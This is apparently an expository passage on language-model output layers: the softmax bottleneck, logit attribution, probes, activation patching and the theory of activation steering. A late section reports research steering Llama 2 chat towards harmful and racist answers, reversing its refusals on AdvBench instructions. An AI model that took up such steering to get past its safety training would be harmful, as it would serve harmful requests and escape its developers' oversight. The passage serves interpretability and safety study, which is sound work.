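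Mixtures are one way to produce a high rank. The logarithm of an average of two distributions is not a linear combination of their logarithms, so contexts with different averages can add linearly independent rows to the matrix of log-probabilities, even if the components fit easily into d dimensions.

### The mixture of softmaxes

Yang and colleagues' remedy was to average after the softmax. Their output layer takes the last state of the network, g, and computes K hidden states from it, each by multiplying g by a separate matrix and squeezing the entries between −1 and 1. It also computes K weights π_k from g, which are positive and sum to one. The probability of token i is

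p_i = Σ_k π_k exp(u_i · h_k) / Σ_j exp(u_j · h_k).

All K softmaxes share the same unembedding matrix. The squeezing rules out the hidden states −2 and 2 of the one-dimensional example, but the states −0.5 and 0.5 give the same logits if the unembeddings are −4, 4 and 0. A layer with K = 2 and equal weights could then produce the average for "Sam is my" exactly.

The best language models at the time were recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time and carry a single state forward. Yang and colleagues added the mixture to a leading model of this kind and adjusted the layer sizes to keep the number of parameters about the same. The table below compares perplexities on test data. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of each correct word, so lower is better. In dynamic evaluation, the model continues to train on the test text as it processes it.

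| Test data | One softmax | Mixture of softmaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 57.3 | 54.4 |
| Penn Treebank, dynamic evaluation | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| WikiText-2 | 65.8 | 61.5 |
| WikiText-2, dynamic evaluation | 44.3 | 40.7 |
| 1B Word | 42.8 | 37.1 |

"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" also tests whether the gain came from averaging probabilities, using a layer that averages the K hidden states first and then applies one softmax. The output of this layer is a weighted geometric mean of the K distributions, not a mixture. The layer beat the ordinary model on Penn Treebank and was slightly worse on WikiText-2, but the mixture of softmaxes beat it on both. The ranks of the tables of log-probabilities on Penn Treebank, which has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, are consistent with this result. The mixture's table had rank 9,981, while the ranks for the ordinary softmax and the averaged hidden states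 were 400 and 280, equal to their numbers of dimensions.

Going from 3 softmaxes to 15 raised the rank from 6,467 to 9,981 and lowered the perplexity from 58.6 to 56.0. With 20, the rank stayed the same and the perplexity got slightly worse. The mixture did not help models that predict single characters, whose vocabulary is too small for a bottleneck. These results are good evidence that rank mattered for the small models of the time.

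The output of such a layer is a weighted average of distributions, but the components need not correspond to behaviours. Training rewards only next-word prediction, and Yang and colleagues designed the layer to increase rank, not to separate behaviours. They do suggest that choosing a component could resemble choosing a topic. The layer also draws a new component for every token, so it isn't automatically a mixture over texts.

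Other researchers tried to raise the rank without averaging several softmaxes. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) replaced the softmax with a related function that needs no extra parameters, and *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) applied a learned increasing function to each logit.

### Output layers in current models

In *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), Godey and Artzi observe that very different recent architectures use the same output layer, a single linear map followed by a softmax. They measure this layer's effects in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3.

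Many large models contain "mixture of experts" layers, in which a small network selects a few of many feedforward components for each token. The layer adds up their weighted outputs in the hidden states, before the softmax, although its name can suggest that it mixes output probabilities. Yang and colleagues pointed out that such models have the same rank limit as other models with a single softmax. A model with one expert for polite text and another for rude text would not output an average of polite and rude predictions.

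Mixtures of softmaxes are slower to train than a single softmax because each component needs its own pass over the vocabulary. With up to 15 components, training usually took two to three times as long. Godey and Artzi add an objection about learning. During training, an error signal with one entry for each token in the vocabulary has to pass back through the output layer into a hidden state with far fewer entries. In the models they measured, the signal lost 95% to 99% of its magnitude in this step. Mixtures can express more distributions, but their error signal still has to pass into the same small hidden state.

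One of their experiments shows that a model can fail to learn an output that its final layer could easily express. They trained a transformer with 576-dimensional hidden states on an invented language in which every text repeats one random symbol. In principle, two dimensions are enough to express the correct outputs. With 16,384 symbols the model learned to repeat, but with 131,072 it produced mostly wrong symbols, although it had seen each one about 300 times. So even where a single softmax could represent a mixture of good and bad behaviour, training may not find that representation.

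### How much one softmax can express

Recent results suggest that the bottleneck is less restrictive than the rank condition implies. The condition requires exact agreement on every token, but most of a vocabulary has almost no probability in any given context. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) considers only the m most likely tokens. It proves that even a random unembedding matrix allows accurate probabilities for these tokens when m is fairly large, and experiments with random and trained matrices support the result.

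For a simpler case, *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) proves that 2k dimensions are enough to represent a distribution that is uniform over any k tokens and zero elsewhere. The softmax approaches these zeros as the logits grow but never reaches them. For k = 1 the theorem requires two dimensions, which is why *friend* can't win in the one-dimensional example. In two dimensions, the words can be placed on a circle, so that each lies furthest out in some direction.

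By this count, 4,096 dimensions allow k to be as high as 2,048. An equal mixture of two components that are each uniform over 1,000 tokens, with none in common, is uniform over 2,000 tokens and needs twice as many dimensions as either component. The theorem assumes exact hidden states and unembeddings chosen for the purpose. When the hidden states are slightly off, the result of Zucchet and colleagues requires more dimensions, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size divided by k.

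Token rankings give another measure of how much the output layer restricts a trained model. Finlayson and colleagues took one ranking of all tokens by probability from the base version of Olmo 3 8B. They then searched for a hidden state that would produce the same ranking through the unembedding matrix of the Instruct version, which was trained further as an assistant. Such a state existed for the top 2,480 tokens but not for the top 2,481. The test used only one ranking and ignored the probabilities themselves, but it suggests that the restriction takes effect far lower in the ranking than the tokens a model is likely to produce.

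A single softmax can therefore probably come close to an average of a good and a bad distribution for the likely words. As in the two-dimensional toy model, the hidden state that produces this approximation need not lie between a good state and a bad state. The layers below would have to compute such a state for each weighting of the two distributions, and two clusters of hidden states are not evidence that they do.

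In a well-behaved model, the words that would count as bad behaviour are unlikely. If the bad component has a weight of one in a million and gives an insult a probability of 10%, the mixture gives that insult a probability of one in ten million. An output layer can get this value wrong by a large factor and still get the top thousand tokens right. The results on likely tokens therefore don't guarantee that a single softmax can represent a mixture with a very small bad component, which is the case that matters most for Wolf and colleagues' theorem.

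### Low rank across prompts

The bottleneck limits what a model can predict one token ahead. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied predictions further ahead. They built tables with one row for each prompt and a block of columns for each possible continuation, containing the logits for the token after that continuation. With d-dimensional hidden states, each block has a rank of at most d. But a table with thousands of blocks could have a rank thousands of times higher, so the one-token bottleneck doesn't guarantee that the whole table has a low rank.

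The tables nevertheless came close to low rank. Singular values measure how much each successive dimension contributes to a table, and in OLMo-7b the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to 1/i^0.536. If this exponent is above one half, a fixed rank achieves a given accuracy however large the table becomes, but if it is below one half, the necessary rank grows with the table. The measured exponent is only just above one half, but it hardly changed as the tables grew, and most of the other models tested also had exponents slightly above one half. An untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374, so the structure comes from training.

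Golowich and colleagues used this structure to generate text. They approximated the logits after one Wikipedia passage by a weighted sum of the logits after other passages. They continued the passage by computing the same weighted sum at each step and sampling from its softmax. Over 15 tokens, the KL divergences from the model's real predictions added up to 2.85, compared with 17.77 for the same model with its context cut to five tokens.

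The passages combine in the logits, before the softmax, and some of their weights can be negative, so they form a linear combination (addition in Finlayson's sense) rather than a mixture.

If a model mixed a few behaviours, we would expect low rank in its table of probabilities rather than its table of logits. Suppose a model has a bad component P₋ and a good component P₊, and the prompt affects only their weights. The probability of any continuation f after a prompt s is then w(s)P₋(f) + (1 − w(s))P₊(f), so a table of these probabilities has a rank of at most two. The table of their logarithms can have a much higher rank. Real components would also respond to the content of the prompt, which would raise the rank of the probabilities too. Low rank in the logits is therefore no evidence for a mixture of a few behaviours, though it doesn't rule one out. It fits better with changes of prompt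 adding to the logits and so shifting the log-odds between possible next tokens.

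## Reading a behaviour from logits and log-odds

The contributions of a model's parts to its logits add up before the softmax, so researchers who want to know which parts produce a behaviour often compare the logits of two tokens that stand for different ways of behaving. The difference between the two logits is the log-odds of the tokens. A weighted sum of the logits of more tokens can reproduce the score of almost any linear probe on the final hidden state, so if a flat boundary separates good from bad states there, the two groups remain separable in the output. This separability doesn't determine how often the model behaves badly, because that depends on probabilities.

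### Adding up contributions

Direct logit attribution divides a logit among the components of a model. The residual stream r just before the last normalisation is the sum of the embedding and the layers' additions:

r = c_0 + c_1 + … + c_n.

An attention component is itself a sum of several heads, so each head can have its own term. Each head collects information from other positions in its own way.

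Of the steps in the last normalisation, subtracting the mean and multiplying by the gain are linear, so a single matrix N can do both. With s for the standard deviation and o for the offset, h = N r / s + o. Putting the sum in place of r gives

z_i − z_j = Σ_k (u_i − u_j) · N c_k / s + (u_i − u_j) · o.

Each term in the sum is one component's contribution to the log-odds of token i against token j. Only s is non-linear, because it depends on all the components together. If we fix s at its value for the given text, the contributions add up exactly.

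In the three-word model, the hidden state after "He is my" is (4, 0). Ignoring normalisation, suppose that one component writes (1, 1) and another writes (3, −1). The first raises the logits of "father" and "mother" equally, so it contributes nothing to the log-odds between them. The second contributes all 4. For "father" against "friend", the first contributes −0.5 and the second 1.5. A component's importance therefore depends on the two tokens being compared.

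Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so a contribution of 4 multiplies the odds of "father" over "mother" by about 55. If some heads favour a good answer and others a bad one, the softmax multiplies their effects and normalises the result, rather than averaging a good prediction with a bad one.

Holding s fixed can give credit to a component that makes no difference. Suppose the normalisation only rescales the vector to length 4, and two components write (3, 0) and (1, 0). The second gets credit for 1 of the 4 units of log-odds between "father" and "mother". But without it the sum would be (3, 0), which the normalisation would still rescale to (4, 0). *READ* (2026) measured this effect in a video model, whose classifier serves as the unembedding matrix. Between 32% and 44% of the direction used for attribution had no effect on the logit, because it only changed the length of the residual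 stream.

### Mary or John

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used logit differences to trace a behaviour through GPT-2 small. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences, but its average probability was 49%, so about half of the probability went to other tokens.

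To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced what each head, one at a time, sent directly to the logits with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them attend to the right name and copy it, and are called name mover heads. The researchers checked this by taking the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding of each name, as in direct logit attribution. The more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They did not scale the dot products for the final normalisation, because approximating the scaling was complicated and gave similar results.

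Two other heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, which would reduce its training loss when it is wrong. Working backwards from the last layers, they also found heads that detect the repeated name and heads that turn the name movers' attention away from it. The full circuit has 26 heads. When they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages and left the feedforward components intact, the model kept 87% of the logit difference.

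Removing a head can change the logit difference by less than the head contributes to it, because other heads compensate. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a later study in which such compensation made up for about 70% of a removed component's contribution. The circuit was also incomplete. By searching for the worst cases, Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the logit difference very differently in the circuit and the full model, by up to 3.09.

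The task remains a standard test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study the roughly 20% of prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. That rate is far higher than the 0.7% of prompts in which the wrong name beat the right one, perhaps because this paper counts an answer as correct only if it also beats every other token. The circuit is now so well known that GPT-5 described its main groups of heads in an answer printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), although it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

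*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses attribution to divide the logit of a reply's first token among heads and parts of the prompt, ignoring the normalisation. *reward-lens* (2026) applies attribution to reward models, which give a whole reply a single score. These models have no final softmax, so the contributions add up to the score itself. The paper warns that attribution is only observational, and that its results can differ from those of experiments that change the model.

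In newer models, many more heads can contribute to a behaviour. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave three models with three to four billion parameters a list of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and had them label a new sentence. About ninety heads in the upper layers copied the matching label, and about two dozen suppressed the label that appeared last. No head directly contributed more than 0.2 to the logit, so an answer with log-odds of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. The contributions of all the components still added up to within 0.05 of the model's logit.

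### The logit lens

One can also apply the output layer to hidden states from earlier layers. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the residual stream after a middle layer, applies the last normalisation and the unembedding matrix, and lists the tokens with the highest logits. This shows roughly what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. But a middle layer may not store information in the form that the output layer uses. The tuned lens, from 2023, therefore first transforms the state, using a mapping trained on a collection of texts.

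The texts used to fit a lens can greatly affect its output. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted another trained lens to the same model, Ministral-3-8B, once on English text and once on Chinese. At one layer, the two versions gave different top tokens for every prompt, whereas refitting in the same language changed the top token for at most 10% of prompts. If a lens shows English words while the model is processing Chinese, that alone is not evidence that the model works in English.

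Tokens are a crude way to read meanings, even at the final layer, because a token like "bug" has one row in the unembedding matrix whether it means an insect or a software fault. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit of "bug" in a small Qwen model was 20.37 higher than that of "insect". To see which meaning was responsible, He and colleagues divided the rows into features shared by many tokens. The largest contributions came from features about software defects.

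### A probe as a weighted sum of log-probabilities

A probe on the final hidden state h computes the score w · h + b without using the unembedding matrix. If that matrix meets one condition, the output probabilities also determine this score exactly.

Give every token a weight v_i, so that all the weights sum to zero. Since log p_i = u_i · h − A(h),

Σ_i v_i log p_i = (Σ_i v_i u_i) · h − A(h) Σ_i v_i = (Σ_i v_i u_i) · h.

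When the weights v_i sum to zero, the term A(h), which made the log-probabilities non-linear, cancels. He and colleagues call a score with such weights a contrast. The simplest contrast is the log-odds of two tokens, with weights of 1 and −1. For a contrast to reproduce the probe, its weights must also satisfy Σ_i v_i u_i = w.

Let ū be the plain average of the rows of U, in which every token counts equally, and let C be the centred unembedding matrix, with rows u_i − ū. Suppose that C has full column rank, which means that no direction in hidden space is perpendicular to all of its rows. Then CᵀC has an inverse, and one can choose

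v = C (CᵀC)⁻¹ w.

These weights sum to zero because every column of C does. Multiplying both sides by Cᵀ gives Cᵀv = w, which is the same as Σ_i v_i (u_i − ū) = w. Because the weights sum to zero, ū drops out and leaves Σ_i v_i u_i = w. So for every hidden state h,

w · h = Σ_i v_i log p_i.

If a flat boundary separates two groups of final hidden states, a flat boundary also separates their log-probabilities and gives every text the same score as the first boundary did. The boundary is generally curved in the probabilities.

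In the three-word model, take the probe w = (1, 1), which adds the two entries of the hidden state. The weights are −2 for "father", −2 for "mother" and 4 for "friend". After "He is my", the logits are 4, 0 and 3, so the weighted sum is −8 + 0 + 12 = 4, which equals the sum of the entries of the hidden state (4, 0). Log-probabilities would give the same result, because they differ from the logits only by A(h), which cancels since the weights sum to zero.

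The result holds for every probe only if C has full column rank. Otherwise, some direction has the same dot product with every row of U, so moving a hidden state along it does not change the output probabilities. These probabilities therefore do not determine the score of a probe that uses this direction.

When the condition holds, someone who knows the exact next-token probabilities can tell good and bad states apart as well as the probe can. This may be of little practical use. A model with 4,096 entries in its hidden state might require the probabilities of 4,097 tokens, many of them far too unlikely to estimate from samples of text. If the rows of C hardly vary along w, the weights are also very large, and two groups separated by a wide margin can have almost identical probabilities.

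The proof also applies only to the final hidden state, whereas many probes use earlier layers. It does not cover Google's Gemma 4 models either. He and colleagues note that these models pass the logits through a non-linear cap, so even the log-odds of two tokens are not linear in h.

### Two-option questions

A question with two possible answers lets one measure a behaviour by comparing two tokens. For example, a prompt that tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, might describe a user who favours a new tax and ask whether the tax is a good idea, with the options (A) yes and (B) no. The log-odds of "A" against "B" then measure how strongly the model leans towards agreeing with the user. These log-odds equal (u_A − u_B) · h, so one can divide them among the model's heads as in the Mary and John example.

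A careful test swaps the two options in half of the questions so that a general preference for the letter A does not look like sycophancy. The sycophantic states then lie on both sides of the boundary between "A" and "B", so the direction that decides the answer does not separate them from honest states. If sycophantic and honest states form separate clusters, they must differ in some other direction, or in an earlier layer, before the model has chosen a letter.

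The experiments of Gao and Gao are consistent with this account. Attention heads in the middle layers encode whether each example sentence is pleasant or unpleasant. Heads in the upper layers attend to examples that match the new sentence and copy their label. When the researchers swapped the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the correct label for the same sentence was reversed, and the log-odds in the Qwen model shifted by 7.18.

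The log-odds of "A" against "B" also do not show whether the model is likely to answer with a letter at all. If "A" has a probability of 0.6% and "B" has 0.2%, the odds are three to one, just as they are with 75% and 25%. In the first case, though, the model will almost always begin its reply with something else.

### Scores for sets of tokens

Many behaviours have several possible first tokens. A refusal, for example, can begin with "Sorry", "Unfortunately" or "I", though "I" can also begin a helpful answer, and no score for the next token can detect a behaviour that shows only in later ones. To measure how likely the model is to use any token in a set S, one can take the log-odds of the set against all other tokens:

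L(h) = log Σ_{i in S} exp(u_i · h) − log Σ_{j not in S} exp(u_j · h).

A(h) cancels again, but each of the two terms is the log of a sum of exponentials, so their difference is generally not linear in h. To see how it responds to a small change, differentiate the term for S. The derivative of exp(u_i · h) is exp(u_i · h) u_i, and dividing by the sum gives a weighted average of the rows u_i, with weights proportional to the model's probabilities. Over the whole vocabulary, this average is what Park and colleagues use as the gradient of A(h), the mean unembedding. Call it m_S if it includes only the tokens in S and m_R if it includes only the rest. The gradient of the score is then

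∇L(h) = m_S − m_R.

For small changes in h, the score behaves like the log-odds of two tokens whose unembeddings are m_S and m_R. A larger change alters the probabilities within each set, and therefore the averages m_S and m_R.

The table below gives the log-odds of a parent ("father" or "mother") against "friend" in the three-word model. The last column gives a simpler score, the average logit of "father" and "mother" minus the logit of "friend".

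| Hidden state | Probability of father or mother | Log-odds of the set | Gradient | Average-logit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), after "He is my" | 0.73 | 1.02 | (0.23, −0.73) | −1 |
| (2, 2), midpoint | 0.42 | −0.31 | (−0.25, −0.25) | −1 |
| (0, 4), after "She is my" | 0.73 | 1.02 | (−0.73, 0.23) | −1 |

Extrapolating from the gradient at (4, 0) gives log-odds of −0.91 at the midpoint, but the true value is −0.31. The average-logit score is exactly linear, but it depends on the geometric mean of the two words' probabilities rather than their sum, so it stays at −1 while the probability of a parent falls from 0.73 to 0.42 and rises again.

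In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the log-odds of a set S to study how Llama 2 chat models avoid a forbidden word. They asked the models to complete facts such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" while forbidding them to say, for instance, "California". Forbidding the right answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with forbidding a wrong one. S contained the answer in every mixture of upper and lower case.

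To study how a 7-billion-parameter model suppresses a right answer that its prompt forbids, researchers divided the model's last residual stream into 1,057 components: the embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feedforward components. They started with the model's state on a prompt that forbade a wrong answer, replaced one component with its value from the prompt that forbade the right answer, and measured the change in the right answer's log-odds. Replacing the 35 most important components together was enough to suppress the right answer as strongly as forbidding it in the prompt did.

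The separate effects of the components added up to less than their joint effect. The researchers changed only the final sum, so no component could react to a change in another. The gap must therefore come from the normalisation and the log-odds of the set, which are the two non-linear steps after that sum.

*Forbidden Facts* also proves that log-odds add exactly in one case. If the logit of a single token rises by c and all other logits stay fixed, the token's log-odds against the rest of the vocabulary rise by c, because the sum over the other tokens does not change. The same is true of a set of tokens if all their logits rise by the same amount. A change in the hidden state rarely does this, since it usually moves all the logits by different amounts.

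### The case for probabilities

Earlier work judged steering by its effect on logit differences. A direction for gender, for example, should change the log-odds of "king" against "queen" but not those of "king" against "King". Park and colleagues object that other logits can alter the probabilities of two tokens while the difference between those tokens' logits stays the same, and that the size of a logit difference is not proportional to the change in probability. They therefore test their own method, dual steering, by its effects on the output distribution.

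In the three-word model, for example, moving the hidden state from (4, 0) to (8, 4) changes the logits from (4, 0, 3) to (8, 4, 9). The log-odds of "father" against "mother" stay at 4, but the probability of "father" falls from 0.72 to 0.27 because most of the probability goes to "friend".

Something similar happened in GPT-2 when Wang, Variengien and colleagues added a sentence to the prompts about Mary and John.

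| Added sentence | Average logit difference | Average probability of the right name | Wrong name ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Repeats the wrong name | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Repeats the right name | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

Repeating the wrong name barely changed the logit difference but raised the probability of the right name by 10 percentage points. Repeating the right name reduced the logit difference by about two thirds and the probability of the right name by 13 points. The two changes in probability are similar in size, but only repeating the right name made the model confuse the names often.

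The main argument for logit differences is that they isolate the choice between two names from the question of whether the next word is a name at all. Heimersheim and Nanda also argue that logit differences fit the way a transformer works, because its components add vectors to the residual stream. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 contributes the same amount to the log-odds whatever the other components do, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. They estimate that raising a logit by 2 can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

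### Choosing a measure for activation patching

The measure researchers choose can determine which components they find. In activation patching, they run a model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the outputs of its components. They then run it on an altered prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and replace one component's output with the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the component probably carries information about the landmark.

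Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested an earlier claim that models recall such facts mainly at the last token of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, they compared the effects of patching feedforward components at this token and at the tokens in the middle of the name. The effects at the last token were 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference, which is much weaker support for the claim.

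Probability can also miss a component that works against the right answer. On an altered version of the Mary and John sentences, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here required a reduction of 0.027. One of the two heads known to lower the right name's logit reduced the probability by only 0.022 and missed the threshold, although the logit difference identified it. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005, and it identified neither head. They recommend the logit difference for this reason.

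Counting how often a patch changes the model's preferred answer is an even cruder measure. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers the logit difference to this count. The logit difference between the names averages about 3.5, so a patch could remove most of it without putting the other name ahead, and the count would miss the change.

A logit difference can mislead when a patch damages the model. Suppose the log-odds of "Paris" against "Rome" are 5 on the original prompt and −5 on the altered one. A patch that made every token equally likely would bring them to 0, halfway back to the original value. It would appear to restore half of the behaviour, even though the probability of "Paris" would be tiny. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they recommend calculating several measures and checking the log-probability of each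 answer separately. They suggest the KL divergence for comparing whole output distributions.

For behaviours with many possible tokens, adding up probabilities is often the most natural choice. In one task in *Beyond Patching* (2026), the model must complete a year with two digits that make it later than a given year. The score is the total probability of the correct endings minus that of the incorrect ones. The paper also reports differences in probability for single tokens, because logits can mislead when neighbouring tokens take up much of the probability.

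For rare behaviours, though, probabilities can make an important change look negligible. *Forbidden Facts* points out that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in its logit, although the probability rises by less than one percentage point. Similarly, if a change to a model raises the probability of an insult from one in a million to one in 1,000, the increase is only 0.1 percentage points, but the log-odds rise by 6.9. The log-odds make it much easier to find the components responsible for the change, while the probability shows how often users will see an insult.

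## Steering along a direction that separates good from bad answers

Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs, usually one that points from bad states towards good ones. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) claims that as steering gets stronger, the model's tendency to give good answers rises along an S-shaped curve, while its ability to answer unrelated questions falls with the square of the steering strength. The first claim follows from the softmax, but only if the steering vector separates the unembeddings of good and bad answers, not merely good and bad hidden states.

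### The behaviour score

The theory starts with answers of one token, each of them either good or bad. The behaviour score B is the total probability of the good answers minus that of the bad ones, so it runs from −1 to +1. If L is the log-odds of the good answers against the bad ones, then

B = (exp(L) − 1) / (exp(L) + 1) = tanh(L/2),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. A score of −0.5 means that the model gives a good answer 25% of the time, which is a log-odds of about −1.10.

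Suppose that steering changes the final hidden state from h to h + δ. This multiplies the probability of each token i by exp(u_i · δ), before the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Wolf and colleagues assume that δ separates the unembeddings of good and bad answers with a margin Δ, so that for every good token i and every bad token j,

(u_i − u_j) · δ / |δ| > Δ.

Every good token then gains on every bad token by a factor of at least exp(Δ|δ|), and so does the whole set of good answers on the whole set of bad ones. L therefore rises by at least Δ|δ|. They also assume that the length of δ is proportional to the steering strength r, so that |δ| = λr. With B₀ for the score before steering, this gives

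B ≥ tanh(Δλr/2 + arctanh B₀).

The theorem in the paper leaves out the division by two and has tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀), although the last line of its proof includes it. The paper's extension to neutral answers also agrees with the proof when no answer is neutral. For a model that starts at B₀ = −0.5, the two versions give these lower bounds:

| Δλr | Bound in the theorem | Bound in the proof |
|---|---|---|
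| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.00 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

The proof is right. At Δλr = 1 the odds of a good answer rise from 1/3 to about 0.91, so bad answers are still slightly more likely. The slip doesn't affect the shape of the curve, but it means steering has to be twice as strong to guarantee a given score.

The curve is close to a straight line in the middle and flat at both ends. Its slope at r = 0 is proportional to 1 − B₀², which is 0.75 for B₀ = −0.5 but only 0.02 for B₀ = −0.99. Mild steering therefore has little effect on a model that almost always gives the bad answer, even though each step multiplies the odds by the same factor.

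### What the vector has to separate

Researchers normally build a steering vector from the hidden states of contrasting texts, but the theorem requires a vector that separates the rows of the unembedding matrix for good answers from those for bad answers. The clusters that the earlier paper found in LLaMA's hidden states do not show that a vector separates these rows. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge the difference but expect steering vectors to behave similarly on hidden states and unembedding rows.

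The test covered Llama 2 13B and its chat version, with three harmful instructions for each. It measured how far apart the centres of the good and bad tokens moved along δ, and this distance grew with the steering strength. But the two groups were the model's top 40 tokens with steering and its top 40 without it. On average, the top tokens with steering have logits at least as high as the other group's after steering, and no higher before it. At the strength used to choose the tokens, their average logit change therefore can't be smaller than the other group's, even if the steering vector is random. The test also compares centres, whereas the theorem depends on the closest pair of good and bad tokens.

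Requiring the margin to hold for every pair is a strong condition when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. The paper therefore includes a weaker theorem, which allows some bad tokens to violate the margin as long as they have little probability before steering. Steering also raises the probability of these tokens exponentially, so the weaker guarantee holds only up to a certain steering strength.

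### The cost on unrelated questions

A vector for harmlessness shouldn't favour any particular answer to a question about medical genetics, but it will still change the logits of the answers. Let P₀ be the probability of the correct answer before steering, p_i the probability of wrong answer i, and x_i the change in that answer's logit relative to the correct one. After steering, the correct answer has the probability

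P = P₀ / (P₀ + Σ_i p_i exp(x_i)).

For small changes, exp(x_i) is about 1 + x_i + x_i²/2. If the changes are random, some wrong answers gain on the correct one and others lose, so the x_i terms tend to cancel. The x_i²/2 terms add up because they are all positive. Since each x_i is proportional to r, the loss is proportional to r².

The second theorem turns this into an upper bound:

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) k (1 + s²r²/2)).

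Here s measures how strongly steering disturbs the logits, and k, which is at most one half, reflects how loose the estimate is. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely tokens, so the probability is 80% when T is 10.

Because k is at most one half, the bound starts above P₀. It falls below P₀ only when the steering strength r exceeds √2/s, and this threshold is higher if k is less than one half. For the values of s that Wolf and colleagues fitted to their data, 0.33 to 0.66, √2/s ranges from 2.1 to 4.3. At lower strengths, the theorem doesn't rule out that steering makes the correct answer more likely.

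Random changes can shift the probability of the correct answer on individual questions, where the first-order terms rarely cancel exactly. Even on average, their effect depends on the starting point. With two possible answers, they lower the expected probability of the correct one if it started above one half and raise it if it started below. Strong random changes make the model guess, which hurts on questions it knew and helps on questions it would have got wrong. In the paper's tests with four options, the average probability of the correct answer approaches one quarter.

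There is a firmer argument for a quadratic cost. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, look at the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next. A model that has learned the true probabilities already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so the first-order effect of any small change is zero. For a steering vector v added to the final hidden state, the increase is approximately

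½ r² × the variance of u_i · v,

where the variance is over tokens drawn from the model's own distribution, averaged over contexts. This doesn't require random changes. It does assume perfect training, and a simplified model in which each context has its own freely chosen hidden state and there is no normalisation.

The variance is zero only if steering changes every token's logit by the same amount, which leaves the output unchanged. Any steering vector that changes the output therefore makes predictions somewhat worse in contexts where the original predictions were right, though a method that protects unrelated tokens can reduce this harm. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that, in eleven language models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest near zero steering strength and rose as steering got stronger in either direction.

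### Steering Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues steered the pretrained Llama 2 13B towards harmless and non-racist answers, and the chat version towards harmful and racist ones. For each behaviour, they ran 128 pairs of contrasting texts through the model and took the difference between each pair's hidden states at each layer. Their steering vector was the first principal component of these differences, the direction in which they vary most. They added these vectors at a range of layers, with the same strength r at each.

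For racism, they used biased statements from the StereoSet dataset and scored how often the model agreed or disagreed with 100 of them. For harmfulness, they scored whether the model carried out or refused 100 instructions from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. To make the chat model more compliant, they contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones. This did not work on the pretrained model because it complied with both, so for that model they contrasted good and bad responses to harmful requests.

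In all four cases the score followed an S-shaped curve, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to change its sign. The fitted values of Δλ were between 0.5 and 3, while the direct measurement from the unembeddings gave only 0.1 to 0.4. If the fits used the formula as the theorem prints it, the correct fitted values are twice as high, which widens the gap. With Δλ = 0.3 and r = 2.5, the proof guarantees only that the odds of the desired answer roughly double. The measured curves satisfy this lower bound, but they rise too fast for the margin to explain. Wolf and colleagues attribute the gap to their direct estimate, which uses one line for the whole range of strengths, while most of the change in behaviour happens in a narrower part of it.

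The curves for harmful instructions are also weak evidence for the tanh law. The model always produced its most likely token, so each instruction switched from refusal to compliance, or the reverse, at one particular strength. Averaging 100 such switches gives an S-shaped curve whenever most of them occur at moderate strengths, even if the log-odds for each instruction do not rise linearly.

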